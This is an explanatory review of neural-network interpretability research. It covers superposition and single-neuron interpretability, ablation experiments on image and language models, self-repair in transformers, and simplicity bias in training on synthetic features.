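The original example of superposition came from InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to spread from one layer into several dog units in the next. Cammarata and Chris Olah thought this stored the car feature for later units to recover. Recovering it would require a later unit that combines the dog units in the right way, but Cammarata now reports that no later unit does this. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition requires.

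Researchers had found almost no interpretable units in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata blames problems with the network's design, made worse by weak tools for studying it. With later improvements to the design, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader units, such as one for many kinds of car, where the larger ones had separate units for specific cars. This is the most direct challenge to the superposition account, which predicts that a network short of units will combine unrelated features. The evidence comes from one family of image networks.

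Some units still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata explains most of these by "recursive generalization", in which a unit gradually comes to respond to neighbouring cases during training. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Someone who sees the unit only after training could easily mistake its responses for an arbitrary mixture.

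In the language model Qwen3-32B, a unit's activity can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata treats these two "poles" separately and estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of them have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Counting poles separately makes units look simpler, since a unit with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two single-job poles.

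Earlier estimates were far lower. In 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* examined a small model in which the median unit scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. That year, an OpenAI project started by Cammarata found about 1.7% of units interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so the difference doesn't show how much more readable the networks themselves have become.

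### How a unit's output is used

Cammarata's colleagues followed the essay with a technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of its many blocks of units, called experts.

Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activities to zero in each forward pass raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, by 2.9%. The strongest activities are therefore nearly enough for predicting any given token. The model could not necessarily do without 92.2% of its units, though, because the weakest units differ from one token to the next.

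Tigges and colleagues counted a unit's functions by tracing, each time it was strongly active, which earlier units activated it and which later ones used its output. They grouped similar cases into "modes". Most units had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One unit for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. By this measure, a unit can respond to different texts and still have one function if the model uses it the same way each time. Tigges and colleagues accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

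AI agents also wrote a short description of each unit. In one of several tests of these descriptions, another model given only the description could tell passages that activated the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test. If a unit responds only to cows, the description "farming" would probably also separate its passages from random text, because few random passages mention farming.

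A harder test was to replace the unit's real activity, when it was strongly active, with token-by-token predictions. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the unit. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions only summarised the texts already seen.

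### What a unit adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, examine what units output. They explain that a unit multiplies one fixed list of numbers by its activity and adds the result to the shared channel. It can add more or less of that list, or subtract it, but it cannot add one thing for cats and an unrelated thing for cars. If the list encoded both, the unit would add both every time it was active.

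Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model produce "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This single function is clear from the unit's output but not from the texts that activate it. Those texts look like an odd mixture, and an automatic description of them does not mention "John".

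They read the outputs with the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a pattern of activity makes the model more likely to produce later. The lens averages the effects of small changes over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are so noisy that they corrupt the average, and describe a version they developed that discards most of the noise. The 1% figure could therefore change with a better lens.

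The measures of "one concept" in these studies differ enough that their results cannot be compared directly.

| Study | Main network | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | How few units produce a behaviour | About 200 for verb agreement |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Whether the inputs that activate one pole of a unit reflect one main job | Yes for roughly 90% of poles |
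| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | How many ways the model activates and uses a unit | One, or one dominant way, for most units |
| Shone and Dunlap | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, among others | Whether a unit adds unrelated concepts at once | In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases |

Superposition may also be common in one part of a transformer and rare in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the shared channel, where the need for compression is greater, but not among the MLP neurons. One reason is that overlap everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. If Linsefors is right, the toy model could describe the shared channel well but not the MLP neurons.

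### Weak activity and unusual texts

How many functions a unit seems to have depends on how much of its weak activity one counts. Cammarata describes a unit for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. These could be called one broad topic or several narrow ones. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate depends on such choices, and thinks why things share a unit matters more than how many do. In smaller samples examined more closely, about 97% of strong activity did not look like an arbitrary mixture.

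Weak activity could matter a great deal for a rare kind of text and hardly affect the average loss. The 92.2% result is therefore limited evidence for ignoring weak activity, even though the model predicts text almost as well without it. Bushnaq made this point about sparse autoencoders, noting that one could miss half or even 90% of a model's features and still raise the loss only slightly.

The 2.9% figure also doesn't hold for all models and ways of counting. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured what share of their units 23 open models must keep for each token so that loss rises by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share, but more units in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of units rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

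Tigges and colleagues had also left one expert untouched, a shared one that processes every token. By inneratom-ai's count, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active units when that expert is included, instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active units together would lower the share needed to 12%.

inneratom-ai had to preserve the model's predictions for every possible next token, which took 286,000 units. Arora and colleagues needed only 200 because they were preserving just the difference between two forms of a verb, so they could leave out any unit that raised or lowered both forms equally. Even if all 286,000 units were readable, nobody could follow them one by one. Arora and colleagues likewise say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

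Mixture-of-experts models may also make their units look more specialised than they are, because the router, which assigns tokens to experts, sorts the text before any unit processes it. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the units looked almost as selective. They have not yet tested this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

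Another objection concerns the examples used to test the descriptions. If cows always stand on grass in the test photographs, the descriptions "cow" and "grass" predict a unit's activity equally well, so the test can't show which is right. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that researchers want explanations mainly for situations nobody has seen before, and proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, newly invented patterns, and prompts designed to break a model's rules.

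### Whether features are atoms

All these studies assume that it makes sense to ask whether a unit carries one thing or several, but it may not. If a network represented a cow by combining "large", "horned" and "four-legged", a researcher could count one feature or three, and could not tell from the activity alone which count was right. A separate problem is that language models can arrange the days of the week in a ring, as Hewitt notes. A ring takes two dimensions, so no single direction corresponds to the day.

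Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, raised this doubt in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), which questioned the assumption behind much of the work on sparse autoencoders. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) summarises the distinction between a strong claim, that a network represents all features as directions, and a weak claim, that it represents some of them that way.

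Hewitt then tested two ideas that usually accompany the strong claim. The first is that moving further along a direction means more of the same feature. But Hewitt trained a single direction that made a language model perform four different tasks when added to its activity at four different strengths. The second is that adding two directions combines their features. But Hewitt also trained two directions that each produced one task on their own and an unrelated third task when added together.

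One objection is that Hewitt designed these directions to behave strangely, and the directions a model learns by itself may be more orderly. Hewitt replies that nobody has precisely defined what makes a direction natural, and that directions found by averaging or by sparse autoencoders are no more natural than these. The experiments show that a description based on a unit's strong activity may not apply to its weak activity, so researchers need to test both. They do not show that ordinary units behave this way, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

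### Readable units and distributed functions

Even a perfectly readable unit may contribute only a small part of a function. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units, so the fact is distributed across them. The units involved were still readable, since they generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Olah calls this arrangement composition. Redundancy can also make a unit readable but individually unimportant. Each of the ten noisy grass units is readable, but disabling any one of them hardly affects the network's performance. Reading a unit shows what it responds to, but not how much the network would lose without it.

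A polysemantic unit can also be essential. Suppose a network has only one unit that responds to grass, and that unit also responds to telephones. Disabling it would leave the network unable to detect grass. Class selectivity, which is how much more strongly a unit responds to its preferred class than to others, is therefore not enough to establish the unit's importance.

Shone and Dunlap also tested single units as detectors of harmful text. The units generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This result is consistent with a feature spread over several units, which a classifier can combine, but the labels alone could also explain the classifiers' advantage.

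In other experiments, they compared models before and after fine-tuning, a further round of training for a narrower purpose, and found that the fine-tuned models reused functions that units had acquired earlier. This reuse meets one of the two requirements for a learning primitive, that later learning builds on it. The comparison does not test the other requirement, that it stays useful when the environment changes.

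They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model can therefore lose a behaviour while keeping much of what produced it, so its wrong answers are poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

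## Evidence from ablation experiments

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers tested the intuition that image classifiers depend on units that respond to a single class of images. Their conclusions seemed to conflict, mainly because they removed units in different ways and measured the damage differently. Experiments on language models then faced another difficulty, because removing one part of a model often changes what later parts do.

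### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, defined a unit's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. The value runs from 0 to 1. A unit that averages 3 on cows and 1 on everything else scores 0.5.

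A unit with a low selectivity score can still be informative. In a network with 100 classes, a unit that outputs 1 for 50 animal classes and 0 for the other 50 identifies animals perfectly but scores only 0.34. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with mutual information, which also captures information about groups of classes, and got similar results.

Morcos and colleagues set each unit to zero in turn and compared the resulting damage with the unit's selectivity. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, so selectivity was almost unrelated to importance. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, meaning that more selective units tended to matter less. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers and was absent in the later ones. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective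 units might even harm a network, and that studying them could mislead researchers about how it works.

They also removed units cumulatively, in random order, and plotted accuracy against the share removed. For the ten noisy grass units discussed earlier, such a curve would fall slowly from 94% to 87% over the first five removals, then more and more steeply to 50%.

These ablation curves separated networks that had memorised their training data from networks that had learned its structure. Morcos and colleagues forced memorisation by shuffling the labels of some or all of the training images. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost their training accuracy after fewer units were removed. The proposed reason is that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to affect a unit the network relies on.

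The pattern also held without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks of one design trained on ordinary CIFAR-10, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. In another set of 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

If accuracy stays high as units are removed, the remaining units may be compensating for the missing ones, or the network may never have used many of them. High accuracy after ablation is also no evidence against a shortcut, because the test images came from the same source as the training images. Morcos and colleagues left open whether their results extend to test images from a different distribution.

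The replacement value also mattered in the CIFAR-10 networks, where fixing units at their average did more damage than fixing them at zero. Li and Janson found the reverse in GPT-2 small. Zero may be a more typical value in networks whose units output zero for every negative sum.

### Dropout and copies

Dropout is a training method that switches off a random share of the units at every step. Morcos and colleagues argued that a network trained this way can still depend on a few units, because copying a feature to just enough of them protects it against dropout. If a feature has three copies and training switches off 20% of units at random, all three copies are missing in only 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases, but this rises to 0.6³ = 22% if an experimenter later ablates 60% of the units.

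Their experiment fits this account. They trained digit-recognition networks with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Networks trained on shuffled labels kept their accuracy until the share of ablated units reached the dropout rate used in training, and lost it soon after that. Networks trained on true labels stayed accurate under much more ablation. Nobody looked for the copies themselves, so the evidence for them is indirect.

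Dropout can also shift dependence on single units to another layer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, applied 50% dropout to one layer of an image network. Removing a single unit from that layer then reduced accuracy on individual classes much less than it did without dropout, but removing one from the preceding layer reduced it more.

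### Losses that an average hides

Zhou and colleagues mainly studied which classes lose accuracy when a unit is removed. They used a version of AlexNet trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it reduced accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the same layer as the bed unit, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. No single removal in that layer lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

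Looking only at the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, since some classes will do badly by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions from the layer's activity instead of units, and again measured the loss for the worst-hit class. The losses were smaller, so the units carried more class-specific information than random directions did.

Like Morcos and colleagues, they found that ablating selective units reduced overall accuracy less than ablating other units. But accuracy on the worst-hit class fell more when the ablated unit was selective. A selective unit contributes little to average accuracy because most classes don't depend on it, though a few may depend on it heavily. Selectivity only partly predicted which classes those were. A classifier given each unit's selectivity for every class identified the worst-hit class 38% of the time, compared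 with 0.3% expected from guessing.

Accuracy on a class also depends on more than one unit. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference. So information about a class was spread over a group of units, but not evenly over the layer.

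### Pairs and groups

Removing units one at a time can still miss those that compensate for each other. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) tested the removal of pairs of units in a digit-recognition network with 94.6% accuracy and only 20 units in its first layer. Individual units mattered more in such a narrow layer. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 points, while removing another lowered it by only 1.4.

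For some pairs of units, removing both did more damage than the two individual removals added together. With one such pair removed, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes in the test set, although it had classified those same sixes correctly when either unit was removed alone.

Units can also interfere with each other. Removing one unit raised accuracy on fives by 3.14 points and removing another raised it by 0.45, but removing both raised it by 5.16, more than the two separate gains combined. Meyes and colleagues suspect that training produces errors on a few examples of one digit in exchange for correct answers on many examples of others.

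They also retrained a larger image network, VGG-19, after damaging it. When they removed a quarter of the filters in either of its two most important layers, one pass through the training data brought top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses) back to within a point of its original level. Even with about 80% of a layer's filters gone, retraining brought it within four points. As with Lashley's rats that learned a task after surgery, this result shows what the remaining parts can learn, which may differ from what the intact network used.

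In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared ablation with decoding. For each class and each layer of four image networks, they sorted the units into 16 equal-sized groups by selectivity and average activity. For each group, they trained a probe to recognise the class from the group's activity, then ablated the group and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

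Probes did best with two kinds of group, those that responded more to the class than to other images and those that responded less. In all four networks, though, ablation did the most damage when it removed the group that was both most selective for the class and most active. In one layer of AlexNet, removing that group dropped the class "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. Many groups from which a probe could easily read the class made no difference when removed.

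Part of this mismatch may come from the experimental design. A unit that responds to everything except cows is barely active on photographs of cows, so setting it to zero can hardly change how the network classifies them. The unit might still help prevent the network from misclassifying horses as cows, but Hayne and colleagues measured damage only on images of the class in question. Zeroing also moves very active units furthest from their usual values, so some of the damage from ablating active groups may come from out-of-range activity.

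### Training networks without selective units

All these experiments damage a network that grew up with the units in question. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, instead changed what networks learn in the first place. They trained image networks to minimise

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity.

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. The penalty applies to all units at once, including any backups, so redundancy cannot hide the result.

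It was clear in advance that accuracy should fall if networks need selective units, rise if such units do harm, and stay the same if they are incidental. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the same two researchers argue that claims about single units are too often made without this kind of test.

Penalizing selectivity in one network raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6% as average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. Accuracy returned to its starting level when selectivity reached 0.12, and stronger penalties reduced it further. A second network, trained on CIFAR-10, lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested, to as low as about 25% in the first network.

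Penalizing selectivity in single units could shift it to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. Those combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed.

This correction goes further than the one by Zhou and colleagues, but it addresses a different question. A network can be trained to classify images well without highly class-selective units, but an ordinary AlexNet may still need its bed unit to recognise bedrooms. The penalty also discourages one way of coding the classes without removing any feature of the images. The networks trained under it still had to tell the classes apart, and Leavitt and Morcos did not test whether the units became less selective for simpler properties such as edges.

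### Layers that take over in language models

A transformer has attention layers as well as blocks of units. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and add their results to the shared channel.

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues reported the first observed case of self-repair, in GPT-2 small. The model's task was to complete sentences about Mary and John with the right name. When the researchers ablated heads that helped produce that name, other heads partly compensated. The researchers called this backup behaviour and suspected that dropout during training had caused it.

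McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. Their model had 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the score of its preferred answer.

They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the answer's score through the shared channel, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in the score when they ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation should also disrupt later layers that use the missing output.

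Recording the later layers showed why. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer than it had in the intact model. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less when an attention layer that supported the answer was ablated.

In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, ablating a layer that adds 2 to the score of "baseball" would lower the score by only about 0.6. Other attention layers provided more of the compensation after ablations early in the model, while almost all of it came from the MLP blocks after ablations at layer 23.

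The MLP response gives a second reason, besides backups, why ablating a layer may not change the output. Suppose a layer adds *x* to the output and a later block subtracts whatever the layer added. The output is then zero with or without the layer. If instead a backup supplies *x* only when the layer is ablated, the output is *x* either way. When the layer is intact, its contribution reaches the output only in the second case. McGrath and colleagues use these two toy models to explain why a total effect near zero needs further investigation.

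They also warn that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, ranking components by total effect systematically places some of the most important ones too low.

### How complete self-repair is

A whole layer is a large thing to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in several families of models and tested them on the varied text used for training. They define

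self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of every model family tested, but it was rarely complete. It also varied widely from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes the model overcorrected, so that the correct token's score rose when the head was removed. No simple rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired" fitted the data.

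A surprising share of the effect, possibly 30%, came from a step that researchers often ignore. Before a transformer turns the shared channel's contents into scores, it divides them by a number *S* proportional to their overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the contents smaller, so *S* falls to *S′* and all the remaining contributions grow. The change in score is

(*S*/*S′* − 1) × original score + (*S*/*S′*) × change in direct effect.

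Suppose the right token's score is 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, which is less than half of the head's contribution because the 2% change in scale offsets the rest.

"Repair" is a generous term for this effect, because the division only enlarges what the other components had already contributed, including their support for wrong tokens. No other part of the model recomputes what the head supplied. The effect also depends on the ablation method. Among the tokens where one head in a small model contributed most, the scale shifted in the compensating direction for 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

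Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to small sets of MLP units that erase what earlier components have written, with different units active on different prompts. For the Mary and John task, they cite copy suppression as a related partial explanation. In copy suppression, certain heads lower the score of a word that earlier layers already favour. If an ablation makes earlier layers favour the word less, these heads lower its score by less.

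Models are not ablated in normal use, so it is unclear why they develop self-repair. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components, which would favor networks that tolerate the loss. Rushing and Nanda favor the idea that each layer refines the prediction it receives. A later layer would then correct an error left by an ablation as it would any other error, without needing a special backup.

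*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes a test of whether a model's recovery from corrupted inputs depends on particular attention heads. The test makes random groups of four, six or all eight heads in a layer spread their attention evenly over the preceding text, so that they no longer select anything by content. Ablating heads in groups prevents those in the same group from compensating for each other, but heads in later layers could still compensate.

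### Removing a direction instead of a unit

If many units carry the same feature, an experimenter can remove the feature's direction from all of them at once. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, did both kinds of removal in a language model with 125 million parameters. Some of the model's units have an unusual design that combines two values between 0 and 1, *A* and *B*, into either *A* × *B* ("A and B") or *A* × (1 − *B*) ("A and not B"). A few of these units are easy to interpret. One in the first layer separates common function words and punctuation, such as "the" and the comma, from content words such as "Nintendo".

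Removing what this unit adds to the output had little effect. It changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats (a logarithmic unit), and a rise of 0.001 nats lowers a probability of 50% to about 49.95%. Oskin also tested the direction in the first layer's output that separates function words from content words. Removing that direction from the layer's whole output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction did. For the direction of another readable unit, which responds to sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

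This difference would be expected if training had spread each feature over many units, because removing one unit leaves most of the signal along the direction. Oskin concludes that a unit's activity can be good evidence that the model is using a feature even when the unit is not necessary, and recommends ablating directions instead of units in redundant networks.

The figures of 148 and 228 should be interpreted cautiously because a random direction is a weak control. A layer's activity varies much more along some directions than others, and a random direction usually captures little of that variation. Some of the excess damage may therefore reflect how much activity the experiment deleted. A stricter control would be a direction that carried as much activity but had nothing to do with function words.

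Oskin also compared removing the fuzzy-logic units one layer at a time with removing them from all layers together. The separate removals raised the loss by a total of about 3.5 nats, while the joint removal raised it by 5.16 nats, which suggests redundancy across layers. But removing an equal number of ordinary units from every layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so removing that many units of any kind would probably have caused most of the increase from joint removal.

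These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, who found that single units mattered more than random directions in their networks. A unit can matter more than a random direction but less than the direction along which the network encodes the feature.

### Trying every combination

In a small enough network, an experimenter can test every possible set of units. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, ask which units were probably working, given that the network succeeded, whereas an ordinary ablation measures how likely the network is to succeed with a given set of units working.

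If *p* is the network's accuracy with a particular set of units working, their method gives that set a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*) and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. A unit that the network needs will be present in nearly all the heavily weighted sets. A unit that makes no difference will be present in half of them. The importance of unit *i* is

importance = 1 − *H*(*m*ᵢ),

where *H*(*m*ᵢ) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the unit was working. It is 1 bit for a unit that makes no difference, whose importance is therefore 0.

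The table below applies this to two units, A and B, in a network that is right 95% of the time when it has the units it needs and 50% of the time otherwise. The last column compares the joint uncertainty about both units with the sum of their separate uncertainties. Nam and colleagues use the drop from the sum to the joint uncertainty to measure how much units depend on each other.

| How the units contribute | Importance of A | Importance of B | Drop from interaction |
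|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 0.71 | 0 | 0% |
| Either is enough | 0.07 | 0.07 | 9% |
| Both are needed | 0.56 | 0.56 | 10% |

This measure gives low importance to units that can replace each other, unlike Shapley values, which are 0.5 in both of the last two rows. The drop shows that the units interact but hardly distinguishes redundancy from joint necessity. Importance also has no sign, so a unit that consistently does harm can score as high as one that helps.

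Nam and colleagues applied the method to a small network that had learned facts about 350 animals and could perform 36 tasks, such as naming an animal's category. They ablated the layer that specifies which task the rest of the network should perform. A unit's importance had a correlation of 0.66 with its activity, but many highly active units had little importance. Interactions between units accounted for an average drop of only 4.6%, so most units contributed independently. This layer represented only the task, and a layer that represents many things at once might behave differently.

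Since every set starts out equally likely, a typical set leaves out half of the units. Like Shapley values, these figures therefore average over networks far more damaged than a network with only one unit ablated.

### Skills without a location

If each of a network's skills had its own units, deleting all the other units would leave a smaller network with only the desired skill. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried this with an artificial task. Each simple skill is deciding whether an odd number of bits are on in a small, fixed set of input bits. A composite skill is doing the same for the combined bits of several simple skills.

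In one experiment, networks were trained on two unrelated families of skills. The units that mattered least for one family's composite skill were then removed until brief retraining could only just recover that skill. The other family's composite skill often survived in part and could also be recovered. How entangled the two skills were depended on the network's random initialization, even when the design and task were the same.

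The entanglement could be reduced by training the network further on the skill to be kept, with a penalty that pushes all of a unit's weights towards zero together. This moved the skill into fewer units, and pruning then permanently removed the other family's skill.

Michaud and colleagues also pruned MLP units from the language model Llama-3.2-1B while trying to keep its ability to predict Python code. They removed either the units with the lowest estimated importance for Python or units chosen at random. After moderate further training on Python, the two versions performed equally well. The researchers take this as a sign that the model has no separate set of Python units, or at least none that their method can find.

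The retraining weakens that inference because the remaining units may have learned to do what the missing ones did, as with a refitted readout or the repaired VGG-19. The result shows that the model can rebuild the ability from many different subsets of its units, but not that the intact model used all of them equally. The importance scores were also estimates that only moderately matched the effects of real ablations.

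Another experiment in the same study, which removes part of the training data, comes closer to the idea of a learning primitive. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on four simple skills and a 16-bit composite skill that combines all four, and 27 learned the composite skill. When they left out the simple skills, none of 40 networks learned it within two billion examples.

The simple skills evidently helped the networks learn the harder one. Reuse of earlier results, with one hidden layer computing the simple answers and the next combining them, is probably only part of the explanation, because networks with only one hidden layer also benefited. Of 40 such networks, 19 learned the composite skill, though more slowly. The task is too artificial to show how common such effects are in practice.

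### What each kind of removal can establish

The designs differ in what a large loss supports and in what a small loss leaves open.

| What the experimenter removes | A large loss supports | A small loss leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | This network needs the unit for the behaviour measured | Other units may compensate, or the loss may fall on a few classes |
| More and more units in random order | The network has little slack | The spare units may be copies or may never have been in use |
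| A chosen group together | The rest of the network cannot replace what the group provides | A backup may lie outside the group |
| A direction | The network uses activity along that direction, whichever units carry it | The same feature may be available along another direction or in a later layer |
| A kind of unit or a skill, during training | Networks trained this way do not find an equally good solution without it | An ordinary network may still depend on it |

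The first four rows apply when the replacement value does not itself cause errors in later layers and the experimenter has compared the damage from the ablation with the damage from a random removal of the same size.

Combining experimental designs rules out more explanations. A large direct effect with a small total effect indicates that later layers either compensate for the ablation or were already cancelling the contribution, and recording their activity can distinguish the two. If removing one grass unit, a large group of grass units, and the grass direction all leave cow recognition unchanged, and later layers do not respond to the loss, the network probably does not rely on grass.

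## Evidence from training on data with known features

Researchers who construct their own data can vary how well a feature predicts the label (its predictivity) and how easily a network can extract it (its availability). In ordinary photographs, nobody knows exactly how well grass predicts cows or how easily a network can detect it. In these experiments, researchers create inputs with two features that predict the label, train a network in the usual way, and test it on inputs where the two features point to different labels. The network's answers show which feature it relies on.

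### Easy features against reliable ones

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. Readouts fitted to the upper layers of untrained networks recovered colour best, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two of these features each predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was easier to decode than shape when those were the two predictive features, and shape was easier to decode than texture when those were, the same order as before training. In parts of AlexNet, the less decodable feature became harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

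In another experiment, the inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones with two features: an easy one that a weighted sum could extract, and a hard one that needed a nonlinear step, like telling whether two pixels differ. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched only 80% of the time. A readout could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it.

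Hermann and Lampinen used only 256 training examples in this experiment, which may have been too few to learn the hard feature. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, ruled out that explanation in their own experiments. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. One threshold is enough if all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below. If the two classes alternate in seven bands along a line, a classifier needs six thresholds.

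In one test by Shah and colleagues, each input had 50 features. One feature could be used with a single threshold, but it gave at most 95% accuracy because its values were uninformative in a tenth of the examples. Each of the other 49 had seven bands and predicted the label perfectly. To see which features the trained networks used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values across the test examples, which removed its information about the label. Accuracy fell to 50% when they shuffled the simple feature and did not change when they shuffled the other 49 together. The same networks reached 100% when trained without the simple feature, so they had enough data and units to learn the better solution.

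This test works like a resample ablation applied to the input. It removes the information before the network receives it, so a backup copy inside the network cannot hide the dependence.

The networks scored between 98% and 99.9% on their training examples but only about 95% on new ones. They had probably memorised most of the training examples that the simple feature could not classify.

Shah and colleagues call the general tendency simplicity bias and proved that it occurs in a network with one hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output) trained on a simplified version of the data. If each input has *d* numbers, the weights on the simple feature end up roughly √*d* times as large as those on the complex one. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because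 "feature" had no rigorous general definition, and they define it rigorously for networks with one hidden layer.

### Varying predictivity and availability separately

A feature with seven bands differs from a one-threshold feature in kind, which makes it hard to say how much more available one is than the other. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, made availability a number that they could adjust. Each example has a label *y* of +1 or −1, a shortcut feature *z*ₛ and a core feature *z*_c, where

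*z*ᵢ = *yμ*ᵢ + noise.

The noise has a standard deviation of 1 and is correlated between the two features. Guessing the label from the sign of *z*ᵢ is correct with probability Φ(*μ*ᵢ), which is the feature's predictivity. A *μ*ᵢ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and 1.04 gives 85%.

The network never receives *z*ₛ and *z*_c themselves. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

*x* = *α*ₛ*z*ₛ*w*ₛ + *α*_c*z*_c*w*_c,

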